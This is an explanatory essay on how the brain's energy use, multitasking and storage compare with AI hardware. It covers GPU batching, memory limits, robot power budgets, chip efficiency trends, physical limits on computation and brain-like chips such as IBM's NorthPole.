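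*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that networks with more connections per unit face a limit on multitasking, whatever their design. Some networks with few connections among neighbouring units can still multitask well.

*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports the same trade-off in larger networks. Training a network on one task at a time or on several at once can control whether it shares representations between tasks. According to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), the best balance depends on whether fast learning or doing tasks at the same time is worth more in a given environment.

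Some evidence in Pashler's review fits this theory poorly. If shared representations cause the interference, very different tasks should interfere less, yet pressing a button in response to a tone delays naming a digit by hundreds of milliseconds. In other experiments, it made little difference whether the second task was identical to the first or quite different.

The theory can explain this if the tasks share representations in the brain that aren't obvious from outside. But that explanation is too easy to give after the fact unless someone can measure which representations are shared. Petri and colleagues suggest that recordings of brain activity could show which ones are. Their mathematics also treats interference as all or nothing, whereas real tasks can interfere a little.

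### Which kind of parallelism is hard to match

Parallel hardware is a strength of the brain, but the earlier estimates in the energy argument already account for it. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s covers the whole brain, including vision, balance and everything else it does during a conversation. Raising the figure because the brain does these things simultaneously would count them twice.

Multitasking is weak evidence that the brain is hard to match, at least for deliberate work, because people mostly switch between tasks rather than do them at the same time. A machine can avoid this limit if an engineer gives each task its own network or computer, though this takes some extra training and hardware.

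The brain combines one stream of deliberate thought with continuous sensing and movement, all on 20 watts, and that combination is harder to copy. Olin-Ammentorp's argument is strongest on this point. The combination matters a great deal for a robot in a crowded market but much less for a system that writes software or reviews scientific papers, so the argument applies better to when capable robots will arrive than to when machines will match people at cognitive work.

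Breadth of skill could support a stronger claim, because general intelligence requires a wide range of skills and the ability to pick the right one at the right time. Zheng and Meister note that making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, and that a driver switches between judging the distance to the road's edge and reading signs. They speculate that the machinery for this rapid switching might explain why the brain needs billions of neurons for such slow behaviour.

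Doing many kinds of tasks may require less stored information than the number of synapses suggests. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who learned day and night for 100 years at 10 bits per second would take in less than 4 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of what the brain's synapses could hold. This figure could be far too low if people learn a lot that they can't consciously report, although Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of how that would work.

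A system can use its skills one after another, so having many skills doesn't require enough power to run them all at once. The system must still learn them, and the brain's energy advantage over current AI is largest in learning.

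## How computers handle many tasks at once: memory, batching and real-time work

A language model in a data centre can hold hundreds or thousands of unrelated conversations at once, while a person struggles to hold two. The model's energy efficiency depends on handling many conversations together, because a GPU with a single user spends most of its time fetching data from memory. A brain is efficient even though it works for just one person.

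### How a chip produces a token

A language model needs its parameters again for every token it writes. They sit in memory chips beside the processor, so the GPU works through the same cycle each time:

1. It turns the latest token into a list of numbers.
2. It copies the parameters of the network's first layer from memory to its arithmetic units.
3. It multiplies and adds, then passes the result to the next layer.
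4. After the last layer, it picks a token and starts again.

The GPU doesn't have room to keep the parameters next to the arithmetic units. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, but Olin-Ammentorp's figures for the faster storage on the processor itself add up to only 84 megabytes.

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives figures for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Its layers hold about 13 gigabytes of parameters, and an H100 can read at most 3,350 gigabytes per second, so reading the parameters takes 3.9 milliseconds. Each parameter takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 13 billion FLOP. The H100 could do that arithmetic in about 0.013 milliseconds. With one user, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

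In practice the H100 was even slower, taking about 15 milliseconds per token and reaching only 27% of its maximum memory speed. Chen blames the time the CPU needs to start each of the many small operations on the GPU. Recording the whole sequence of operations once and replaying it cut the time to 11.8 milliseconds, so start-up delays explain part of the gap. But each token still took about three times as long as the GPU's memory speed allowed.

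The brain avoids most of this traffic because a synapse stores its strength in the same place where it applies it.

### Sharing the parameters

A GPU can save energy by loading each parameter once and using it for many users' tokens. *SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which every active conversation gets one new token at each step. Conversations drop out when they end, and new ones join while the others continue, so requests don't have to arrive together.

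Olin-Ammentorp summarises the saving in a formula. If b is the number of requests in the batch, then

energy per token ≈ (mb + k)/b = m + k/b

Here k is the part of a step's energy that doesn't depend on the number of users, mostly used to load the parameters, and m is the extra energy for each user. As b grows, each user's share of k shrinks and the energy per token approaches m.

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B200 GPU. In ordinary conversations, it used 0.209 joules per token with 128 requests at once and 0.151 with 512. Those two results imply that m is about 0.13 joules and k about 9.9. The table applies the formula to other batch sizes, at two tokens per word:

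| Requests at once | Energy per step | Energy per token | Energy per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 J | 10.0 J | 20 J |
| 4 | 10.4 J | 2.6 J | 5.2 J |
| 10 | 11.2 J | 1.1 J | 2.2 J |
| 128 (measured) | 27 J | 0.21 J | 0.42 J |
| 512 (measured) | 77 J | 0.15 J | 0.30 J |

The top rows are extrapolated far from two measurements, but they are plausible. Luo and colleagues' GPUs used 17.5 joules per token to run a slightly smaller model one request at a time.

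By this estimate, the GPU uses less energy per word than a talking person's brain, which uses 6 joules, when it serves at least four users at once. Including the rest of the data centre multiplies the energy per word by 1.7 and raises the minimum to seven users.

According to the formula, a GPU step that serves ten requests takes only about 12% more energy than a step that serves one. Running more tasks at once therefore takes little extra energy until the batch gets large, provided that all the tasks use the same model.

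### What users can't share

Each conversation also has its own history, which the model stores as a cache of numbers and rereads for every new token. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, split the data that a GPU reads for each token into a shared part and a private one:

bytes per token = bytes of parameters ÷ batch size + bytes per earlier token × number of earlier tokens

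Batching reduces only the reading of parameters per user, not the reading of each user's history. Qwen-2.5-7B stores about 57 kilobytes for each token in that history. After 1,000 tokens, a history is 57 megabytes, and the histories of about 230 users would require as much reading as the parameters. After 16,000 tokens, it would take only 14 users.

Niu and colleagues added terms for time and fixed overhead, then predicted the energy used in hundreds of new runs. The average prediction for each combination of batch size and history length was within 4% of the measured value. They tested three fairly small models in batches of at most 32, so the predictions could be less accurate for the largest services.

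Long histories also fill the GPU's memory. Chung and colleagues could fit 512 ordinary conversations on the B200, but only 128 when the same model was reasoning at length about science questions. Each token of reasoning took about twice as much energy as a token of conversation. So m rises as conversations get longer, which makes it less constant than Olin-Ammentorp's formula implies.

Delay also limits batch size. A larger batch means more work at each step, so every user waits longer for the next token. Chung and colleagues compared GPUs while allowing at most 50 milliseconds between tokens. For one Qwen model, a pair of H100s used 53% less energy than the newer B200, because the pair could process 128 requests at once within the time limit and the B200 only 64.

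Large companies can easily fill batches. Niu and colleagues report that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 1.2 billion per second. A robot or a private server in a small office may have only one request at a time, so all of k falls on that request.

### How much the brain stores

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes by multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 4.7 bits each. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the figure of 4.7 bits comes from a very small sample.

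In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) reconstructed a block of tissue 0.006 millimetres wide from the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. They used the size of each synapse as a stand-in for its strength, because larger synapses tend to be stronger.

They then looked for places where one axon formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had the same history of signals, so any difference in size should show how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size. In 17 such pairs, including some from two other animals, the typical variation was about 8%. Sizes across the whole sample differed by a factor of 60, and with 8% variation, that range allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits (2^4.7 ≈ 26).

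A stricter standard for telling two sizes apart lowers the result only slightly, to 4.5 bits. Other methods give lower figures. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used data from several mammals and found that a spine's volume or surface area encodes 2 to 3 bits. That would lower the total to between 25 and 375 terabytes.

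Even this may be more than the brain can use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that counting possible states gives the capacity for an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse directly. But a network has to retrieve its memories through noisy spikes. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse would have to average its activity over several minutes to reach the precision they measured.

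On the other hand, the brain can store information in the pattern of connections between neurons. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 nearby neurons, the choice of neuron could store about 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength. So the estimate could be too low as well as too high, and is best used as a rough guide to scale.

### Storing as much in a machine

Matching the brain's storage would take much more hardware than matching its arithmetic. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of memory for its Rubin GPU, the same amount as the largest accelerator in Olin-Ammentorp's survey. Holding the brain's 59 to 590 terabytes would take about 205 to 2,050 Rubins, which would draw 0.5 to 4.7 megawatts at 2,300 watts each. By contrast, a quarter of one Rubin's peak speed would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation.

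Large systems now have enough fast memory for storage on this scale, so Olin-Ammentorp's view that it is infeasible is out of date for them. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, describes a Google supercomputer whose 9,600 chips share two petabytes of memory, more than three times the highest estimate for the synapses. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt site has 12 petabytes of GPU memory.

GPU memory is also an extravagant choice for this job, because it is built for speed. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give ballpark figures for several kinds of memory. They imply the following for 59 to 590 terabytes:

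| Type of memory | Power | Time to read everything once |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4, the kind used in new GPUs | 49–490 kW | 0.03 seconds |
| DDR5, ordinary computer memory | 11–110 kW | 1.3 seconds |
| Flash cards | 0.7–7 kW | 17 minutes |

Ordinary DDR5 memory, which is slower than HBM4, could in principle keep up with the brain, because at 0.7 spikes per second the brain uses an average synapse only about once every 1.4 seconds. Running the memory alone would take roughly 550 to 5,500 times the brain's power. The true figure would probably be higher, since the brain uses its synapses in scattered patterns and computer memory is slower when it fetches small items from many places.

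The brain's large advantage in storage matters for forecasts only if a machine needs that much. Judging by current models, a lot of cognitive work doesn't. Kimi K2.5's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which is less than 1% of the low estimate for the brain's synaptic storage and would fit on two Rubin GPUs.

### Using part of a network at a time

A typical neuron receives about 4,200 signals a second, as Olin-Ammentorp notes, but seldom fires. Mixture-of-experts models are also selective, but more crudely. A small part of the network scores other blocks, called experts, and sends each token to the few that score highest.

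Qwen3-235B-A22B uses about 9% of its 235 billion parameters for each token, while fewer than 0.1% of the brain's neurons start a spike in any millisecond. These percentages measure different things, but they suggest that the brain is much more selective.

Using only some of a model's parameters for each token saves energy, but less than the share of unused parameters suggests. Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen models of about the same size, one that used about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token and one that used all 32 billion. The first used about a tenth as many parameters per token but only 3.6 times less energy. A 235-billion-parameter model used more energy than the 32-billion one despite having fewer active parameters, because it needed more GPUs to hold the inactive ones.

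Using only some of a model's parameters for each token also makes batching less effective. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and each token uses 8 of them. With 32 users generating one token each, there are 256 assignments, so each expert handles one token on average and the GPU hardly reuses the parameters it loads. With 4,096 users, each expert handles an average of 128 tokens. This is why a large mixture-of-experts model can need thousands of simultaneous requests to run efficiently, while a model that uses every parameter may need only about a hundred.

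For a single user, the savings are more direct because the chip can skip the experts it doesn't need, but it still has to keep them all in memory. Ma and Patterson see this as a drawback of the design, which makes training cheaper but increases the memory and communication needed to run the model.

### One model with several senses

Many current models can both translate text and describe photographs, which earlier programs couldn't do, so breadth was once a strong argument for the brain's superiority. The software converts an image into tokens and puts them in the same sequence as the words, so the image can directly affect the text the model generates next. Developers have extended this approach to sound and video, and robot models also produce movements.

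Chung and colleagues found that models from the Qwen 3 family used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token when the input included images, and 1.3 to 15 times as much when it included video. For a small model, much of the increase arose because the CPU couldn't prepare video frames fast enough, which kept batches small and left the GPU underused. Better engineering could remove that part of the increase.

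The brain integrates its senses more continuously than a typical chatbot does. A person keeps watching and listening while speaking, whereas the chatbot takes in an image and then writes its answer without receiving new images. A model can imitate continuous sight by taking in new frames many times a second, but each frame adds tokens to the history it must store and reread.

### Teams of agents

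A computer can also multitask by running many copies of a model, each with its own job. One copy might search for sources while another writes code and a third checks the results. If the copies use the same parameters, they can share a batch just as separate users do. Ten copies working for one person would therefore need only slightly more energy per step than one working alone.

Vahdat says that Google built its TPU 8i for many specialised agents, often "swarming" together on a problem. The chip has 384 megabytes of memory on the processor itself, three times as much as the previous generation, to reduce the time spent waiting for data.

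Unlike parts of a brain, though, agents usually have to communicate by writing and reading messages. At 15 milliseconds per token, a 100-token message takes 1.5 seconds to write, which is far too long for coordinating a hand with an eye but hardly matters for a team of agents writing software over an afternoon.

Extra agents also help only with work that can be divided. If half of a ten-hour job has to be done one step at a time, ten agents can shorten it to five and a half hours at best. Extra agents can also use up the savings from batching by producing more text. NVIDIA says that agentic systems use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications.

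Even so, a data centre can run thousands of office tasks at once, using less energy for each. The claim that machines will struggle to match the brain's multitasking is therefore much weaker than it was for office work.

### Robots

The argument is stronger for a robot that has to see, move, talk and learn on a small power supply. It can't wait for other users to fill a batch, and it may have to react before a response could arrive from a distant data centre.

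Chen measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters handling one request at a time, which Chen says is how robot models such as OpenVLA-7B, π0 and RT-2 run. On the L4, a GPU with less than a tenth of the H100's memory speed, Qwen-2.5-7B took 62 milliseconds per token. Storing its parameters in 4 bits and using software suited to the chip cut this to 17 milliseconds. That is close to the H100's best time of 11.8 milliseconds, although Chen didn't use 4-bit parameters on the H100.

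If a robot's model needs seven tokens to specify one movement, the L4 could produce about eight movements a second and the H100 about twelve. That may be fast enough to stack dishes but too slow to catch one that slips. A robot can compensate for the delay if the model plans several movements at a time, or if a much smaller network handles balance and grip between the large model's decisions. The human body divides the work too, since a person doesn't consciously choose how to stay upright.

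The power needed to talk about what a robot sees is already fairly close to the brain's. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) reports the energy used by Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on a Jetson, a small computer that can fit inside a robot. A 256-token answer took 943 joules. At two tokens per word, that is 7.4 joules per word, compared with 6 for a person. While the model was processing an image, the Jetson's GPU and CPU together drew about 38 watts, nearly twice as much as a brain.

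So a chip can come close to the brain's energy per word without batching, if the model is small. But the person's 6 joules also power balance, hearing, movement and learning, while the Jetson's 943 are used only to look at an image and answer. A 50-watt-hour battery would last for 191 such answers. If the robot needed an answer every second, and the board could work that fast, the battery would run out in just over three minutes. The same energy would run a brain for two and a half hours.

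How much this matters depends on the robot. If its motors use several hundred watts, another 40 for a computer adds little to the total. A small drone has less power to spare. Robots that stay in one building could also send their camera images to a nearby server, where a whole fleet could share one model and supply enough images to fill a batch. They would then depend on a fast and reliable connection.

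Learning is the hardest part to run on board, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model and also requires storing intermediate results. Olin-Ammentorp considers it infeasible at present for large language models to learn this rapidly or to run efficiently without batching.

A company could instead collect its robots' recordings, train the model in a data centre overnight and copy the new parameters to every robot by morning. That would let a thousand robots learn from one robot's mistake, which people can't do as easily. But a robot that drops a wet glass at noon needs to hold the next one differently a minute later. It can keep a note of the drop in the model's history, but the note uses memory and energy for every token that follows, whereas a person's brain makes the adjustment within its usual 20 watts.

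## Hardware efficiency: the trend, the physical limits and brain-like chips

The amount of computing a chip does per joule affects how long a robot can run on a battery and how many tasks a data centre can run on its power supply. That figure has risen for 80 years. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and about every 2.7 years after that.

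Leading AI chips have recently improved faster than the 2.7-year rate. Epoch AI found that their FLOP/s per watt grew by 40% a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles every two years and rises about thirtyfold in a decade.

### What the newest chips add

When Epoch AI published that estimate in October 2024, the most efficient chip for 16-bit arithmetic was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt. If the trend had continued, the best chip of late 2026 would reach about 4.2 × 10¹². Google's eighth-generation TPUs would reach about 4.6 × 10¹² if Google's claim of doubled performance per watt holds for 16-bit arithmetic.

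Nvidia's Rubin is far below the trend on the same measure. Its listed speed and power give 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, only 24% more than the H100, which came out four years earlier. Growth of 40% a year would have made it almost four times as efficient as the H100.

Rubin does much better with shorter numbers. The table gives trillions of operations per second per watt at peak speed:

| Number format | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Improvement |
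|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 8-bit | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.7 times |
| 4-bit | no hardware support | 15 | |

Efficiency rises elevenfold from the H100's 16-bit figure to Rubin's 4-bit figure, but most of that gain comes from using shorter numbers. With the format held constant, the gain is between 6% and 28% a year. Nvidia's choice to devote more of Rubin to short formats also affects these rates, so they don't measure circuit improvement alone.

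Using shorter numbers saves energy because a multiplication circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Ho and colleagues therefore assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplication would use a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Chip makers can't repeat this gain for long, because a number can't be shorter than 1 bit, which allows only two possible values.

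Peak speeds are also a poor guide to how fast a chip does real work. MLPerf, a set of standard tests, measures how long systems take to train or run particular models. In the November 2026 training results, Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300, Nvidia's previous generation, according to NVIDIA (2026). But Rubin is rated at 2,300 watts and the GB300's GPU at 1,400. If both ran at their rated power, Rubin's training speed per watt would be between 15% lower and 20% higher.

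The improvement in running models was much larger. NVIDIA (2026) reports these results for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on tasks for agents:

| | GB300 system | Rubin system |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Energy per token | 27 J | 2.4 J |

Rubin used about an eleventh as much energy per token. At two tokens per word, that is 4.9 joules per word, slightly less than the 6 joules a talking person's brain uses.

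For this comparison, Nvidia picked one run from each system in which users got at least 50 tokens per second on average. The GB300 system handled one request per GPU in its run, while Rubin handled 32. Much of the gain therefore comes from larger batches, and it would probably be smaller if users could accept slower replies. Across three models, Rubin's throughput per kilowatt was five to ten times that of the GB300. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports a larger gain of up to 30 times for recorded sessions of programming agents, based on Nvidia's own measurements.

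The rate at which AI hardware improves depends on what is measured. Since 2022, Nvidia's chips have become only slightly more efficient at 16-bit arithmetic, but its latest systems are many times better at serving agents quickly. Anyone who extends the 40% trend in a forecast should specify which measure they mean.

### The limit for ordinary chips

Nearly all processors today use CMOS, a technology in which transistors switch electric charge on and off to represent ones and zeros. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become before reaching physical limits.

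Ho and colleagues considered three main ways a chip uses energy. Transistors use it when they switch, wires use it when they carry signals, and current leaks through transistors even when they are idle. With an older type of transistor, the 80 billion in an H100 would leak about 520 watts. The newer FinFET design cuts this to about a hundredth of a watt, so they left leakage out of the final calculation.

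That leaves switching and wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire needs to reach a given voltage. A conventional chip turns nearly all of the energy used to charge the wire into heat each time the signal changes.

Ho and colleagues chose a range for each quantity in an ideal future chip that works with 4-bit numbers:

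| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The number of switches comes from the design of a multiplier. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of them, about 30, switch at a time. A real chip also needs transistors to control the calculation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as the multiplier alone would need.

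Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Smaller transistors need less energy, but a wire's capacitance per metre barely depends on its thickness and stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. Halving the voltage would cut the wires' energy use to a quarter. However, today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and at much lower voltages the difference between "on" and "off" becomes too small for complicated circuits to work reliably.

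Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each combination. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP per joule, equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits. This is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. Their summary of the paper gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

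Most of this room remains, since Rubin's listed speeds are still 150 to 310 times below the central estimate, depending on the number format.

An ideal CMOS chip would need less than one watt to do 10¹⁵ eight-bit FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his range, it would need about 85 watts. If these estimates are right, physics doesn't prevent ordinary digital chips from matching or beating the brain's energy per operation.

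However, the calculation covers mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data the longer distance to and from main memory. A table in the paper puts a 16-bit FLOP at roughly 0.15 trillionths of a joule and reading one bit from main memory at about 5 trillionths. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as more than 500 operations. A chip could reach the limit for arithmetic and still use most of its energy moving data and waiting for it.

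Chip makers have also had a fairly weak financial reason to push towards this limit. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. A design that saved half the electricity but cost 10% more to make would have lost money.

### The Landauer limit and reversible computing

The Landauer limit is much further away, about six or seven orders of magnitude below the energy an H100 uses. The chip uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per 16-bit FLOP, enough to erase about 250 million bits at the limit. The gap depends on how many bits a FLOP has to erase. If it erases only 16, the H100 uses about 15 million times the minimum. If it erases one for each of the roughly 480 transistor switches in a simple 16-bit multiplier, the factor is about 500,000.

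CMOS can close only two or three of those orders of magnitude because it needs energy for more than erasing bits. Heat jostles the electrons in a chip, so a switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to store a bit reliably. The control circuits and wires need more.

Reversible computing could in principle get around both limits. A conventional adder replaces two numbers with their sum, which loses information because many pairs have the same sum. If the circuit also keeps one of the original numbers, no information is erased and the calculation can run backwards. The hardware must also recover the electrical energy in its wires instead of discharging them all at once, usually by raising and lowering the voltage slowly.

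Keeping the extra information takes more circuitry, and slower switching means a chip does less work per second. Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate because, they say, engineers would have to redesign devices substantially.

AI developers are unlikely to need reversible computers soon. Ho and colleagues calculate that CMOS chips at their efficiency limit could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year if they used as much energy as the whole world did in 2021. That is around 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. Reversible computing matters more for how capable machines could eventually become than for whether they can match people.

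### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Dettmers, who in 2015 estimated the brain's computation at 10²¹ FLOP/s, thinks hardware progress will end much sooner. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully" and that AI developers have one or two years of scaling left.

Dettmers starts with the movement of data. To do useful work, a chip has to bring data from distant places to one spot and then combine it. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient, but they help much less with the moving. A processor's small cache, for example, is faster than its larger ones mainly because it is closer to the arithmetic units, although they all use the same kind of memory. He says a company could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to make that speed useful.

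In his view, GPU performance for the money peaked around 2018. Since then, designers have added a series of features that each worked once:

- 16-bit numbers
- special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers
- faster memory stacked beside the processor
- hardware for moving data around the chip
- 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers.

He thinks this list is now nearly exhausted. Even shorter number formats would bring trade-offs, such as saving memory but reducing speed. Engineers can still improve how GPUs work together in a rack, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

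Finally, Dettmers believes that steady improvements in AI require exponentially more computation. For years, GPUs also improved exponentially, so developers could keep making progress without exponentially larger budgets. Without better GPUs, developers soon can't afford further improvements.

His conclusion about AGI also depends on his definition, which includes physical work. He thinks the data for training robots is too expensive to collect. He still sees current AI as useful, and in a later essay he says that agents should write more than 90% of code and text.

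Dan Fu, who works on GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later in the company's *Research POV* (2025). He argued that developers are wasting most of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and running the models often reaches less than 10%. Fu added that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what the newest clusters could produce.

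Dettmers and Fu disagree less about the facts than it might seem. Fu points to idle arithmetic units, which Dettmers would expect if memory can't keep up. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), which brought them together, describes Dettmers as stressing the limits of moving data and Fu as stressing the performance still left to gain. Fu thinks that better software, and chips designed together with it, can use much of the idle capacity.

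Fu's gains are also limited. Going from 20% of peak speed to 100% would make training five times faster, but this could happen only once. Energy use would probably fall by less than a factor of five, because an arithmetic unit uses more power when it is working than when it is waiting. But a few such improvements would be enough to keep AI progressing for longer than Dettmers expects.

The Rubin results partly support each side. Dettmers was roughly right about 16-bit arithmetic, where Rubin is only a little more efficient than the H100. Training speed per watt also seems to have changed little since the GB300. But his broader claim that GPUs would stop improving meaningfully was wrong for running agents, since a five- to tenfold gain in throughput per kilowatt is very large for one generation.

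Many of Rubin's gains came from the areas that Dettmers said still had room for improvement. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, reports that Nvidia's changes covered everything from the GPU to the rack, including faster memory and faster links between GPUs. Software helped too, as Fu predicted. Nvidia reran three of the training tests with newer software and got shorter times from the same chips. The next generation will be a better test of whether these gains run out in 2027.

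### Is the brain already near the limit?

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. If so, a brain could in principle run on a millionth of its power, and machines that matched it could keep improving for a long time afterwards. Jacob Cannell disagrees, arguing that the brain is within about a factor of ten of what its kind of computer can achieve.

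Cannell's calculation has two main parts. The first covers synapses. He treats each one as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by the amount of charge that flows. The charge comes in separate particles that move partly at random, so a precise result requires a lot of them. Each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many:

number of charge carriers ≈ 2^(2 × bits of precision)

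Eight bits therefore need about 65,000 carriers, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such operations per second, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

The second part covers wiring. Cannell assumes that sending a bit along a wire uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules for every nanometre, because each tiny piece of the wire has to pass the bit on to the next. The brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites. If they carry 10 bits per second on average, the minimum is

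10 bits per second × 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

A brain that uses 10 to 20 watts in total would then have little room to improve.

The number of carriers depends heavily on the precision. Bartol and colleagues measured 4.7 bits per synapse in rat tissue, and at that precision the formula gives about 700 carriers, almost 100 times fewer. Cannell answers that precision varies between synapses and that the most precise ones use most of the energy.

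*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* raises the more basic objection that these are facts about how brains work, and physics doesn't require a computer to work that way. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single particles), compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog synapse. Physics also sets no minimum energy for moving information. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

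Cannell replied that he was talking about conventional computers, which can't recover the energy in their wires, and he accepted that he should say so more carefully. That narrows his claim considerably, to a prediction about what engineers can build in the near future, and a new kind of wire or circuit could prove it wrong.

Cannell's estimate of the minimum energy needed to send data through wires is too high even for conventional electronics. He helped to fund a small prize for the best technical criticism of his argument, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the winning entries. One considered a 100-metre coaxial cable, which can carry about 160 billion bits per second while losing 0.9 watts as heat. That is about 0.06 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's minimum was about 10 × 10⁻¹⁵, more than 150 times as much.

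Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained why. When the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire at almost the same time. The wire therefore uses no energy copying a bit along a row of tiny cells, as Cannell pictures it. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

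Wires on real chips use about 10 to 100 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit per millimetre, close to Cannell's figure. The entry about the cable attributes this to engineering constraints rather than a theoretical minimum. Cannell's argument therefore describes current chips reasonably well but is weak on the limits of future ones.

The CMOS estimate supports the same conclusion. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote it, also won a share of the prize. At 8 bits, its central figure is roughly 30 to 300 times the brain's 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. That figure is too optimistic because it leaves out main memory, but the two would match only if the brain were near the top of its range and memory used a great deal of energy.

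Even if Cannell were right about the limits, that wouldn't mean AGI is far away. He concludes nearly the opposite, because physics would then allow a 20-watt brain only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which a few current GPUs can already match. A highly efficient brain would make robots on small batteries and rapid improvement after AGI harder to achieve, but a data centre can use more power.

### Chips that copy the brain

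Several companies have built chips that use some of the brain's methods. Some chips do work only when a signal arrives. Others keep memory next to the arithmetic circuits, or calculate with continuous currents instead of ones and zeros. The CMOS estimate doesn't cover these last two methods because it assumes digital chips with separate memory.

Olin-Ammentorp thinks brain-like designs have little to gain from reducing the energy used for multiplication, because the chip industry is already working hard on that. If current trends continue, a digital multiplication could within a decade use no more energy than a signal at a synapse. Olin-Ammentorp sees more promise in dense memory beside the processor, learning on the spot and avoiding conversions between analog and digital signals.

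IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip with 224 megabytes of memory spread among its 256 cores, so it can run a network that fits in that memory without fetching parameters from outside the chip. In 2023, IBM researchers reported that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar 12-nanometre technology. The comparison is fair because neither design benefits from smaller transistors. However, the network used, ResNet-50, is small enough to suit NorthPole very well.

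A year later, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards produced 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token, and each user got a new token in less than a millisecond. IBM reported that they were 73 times as energy-efficient as the GPU with the shortest delay.

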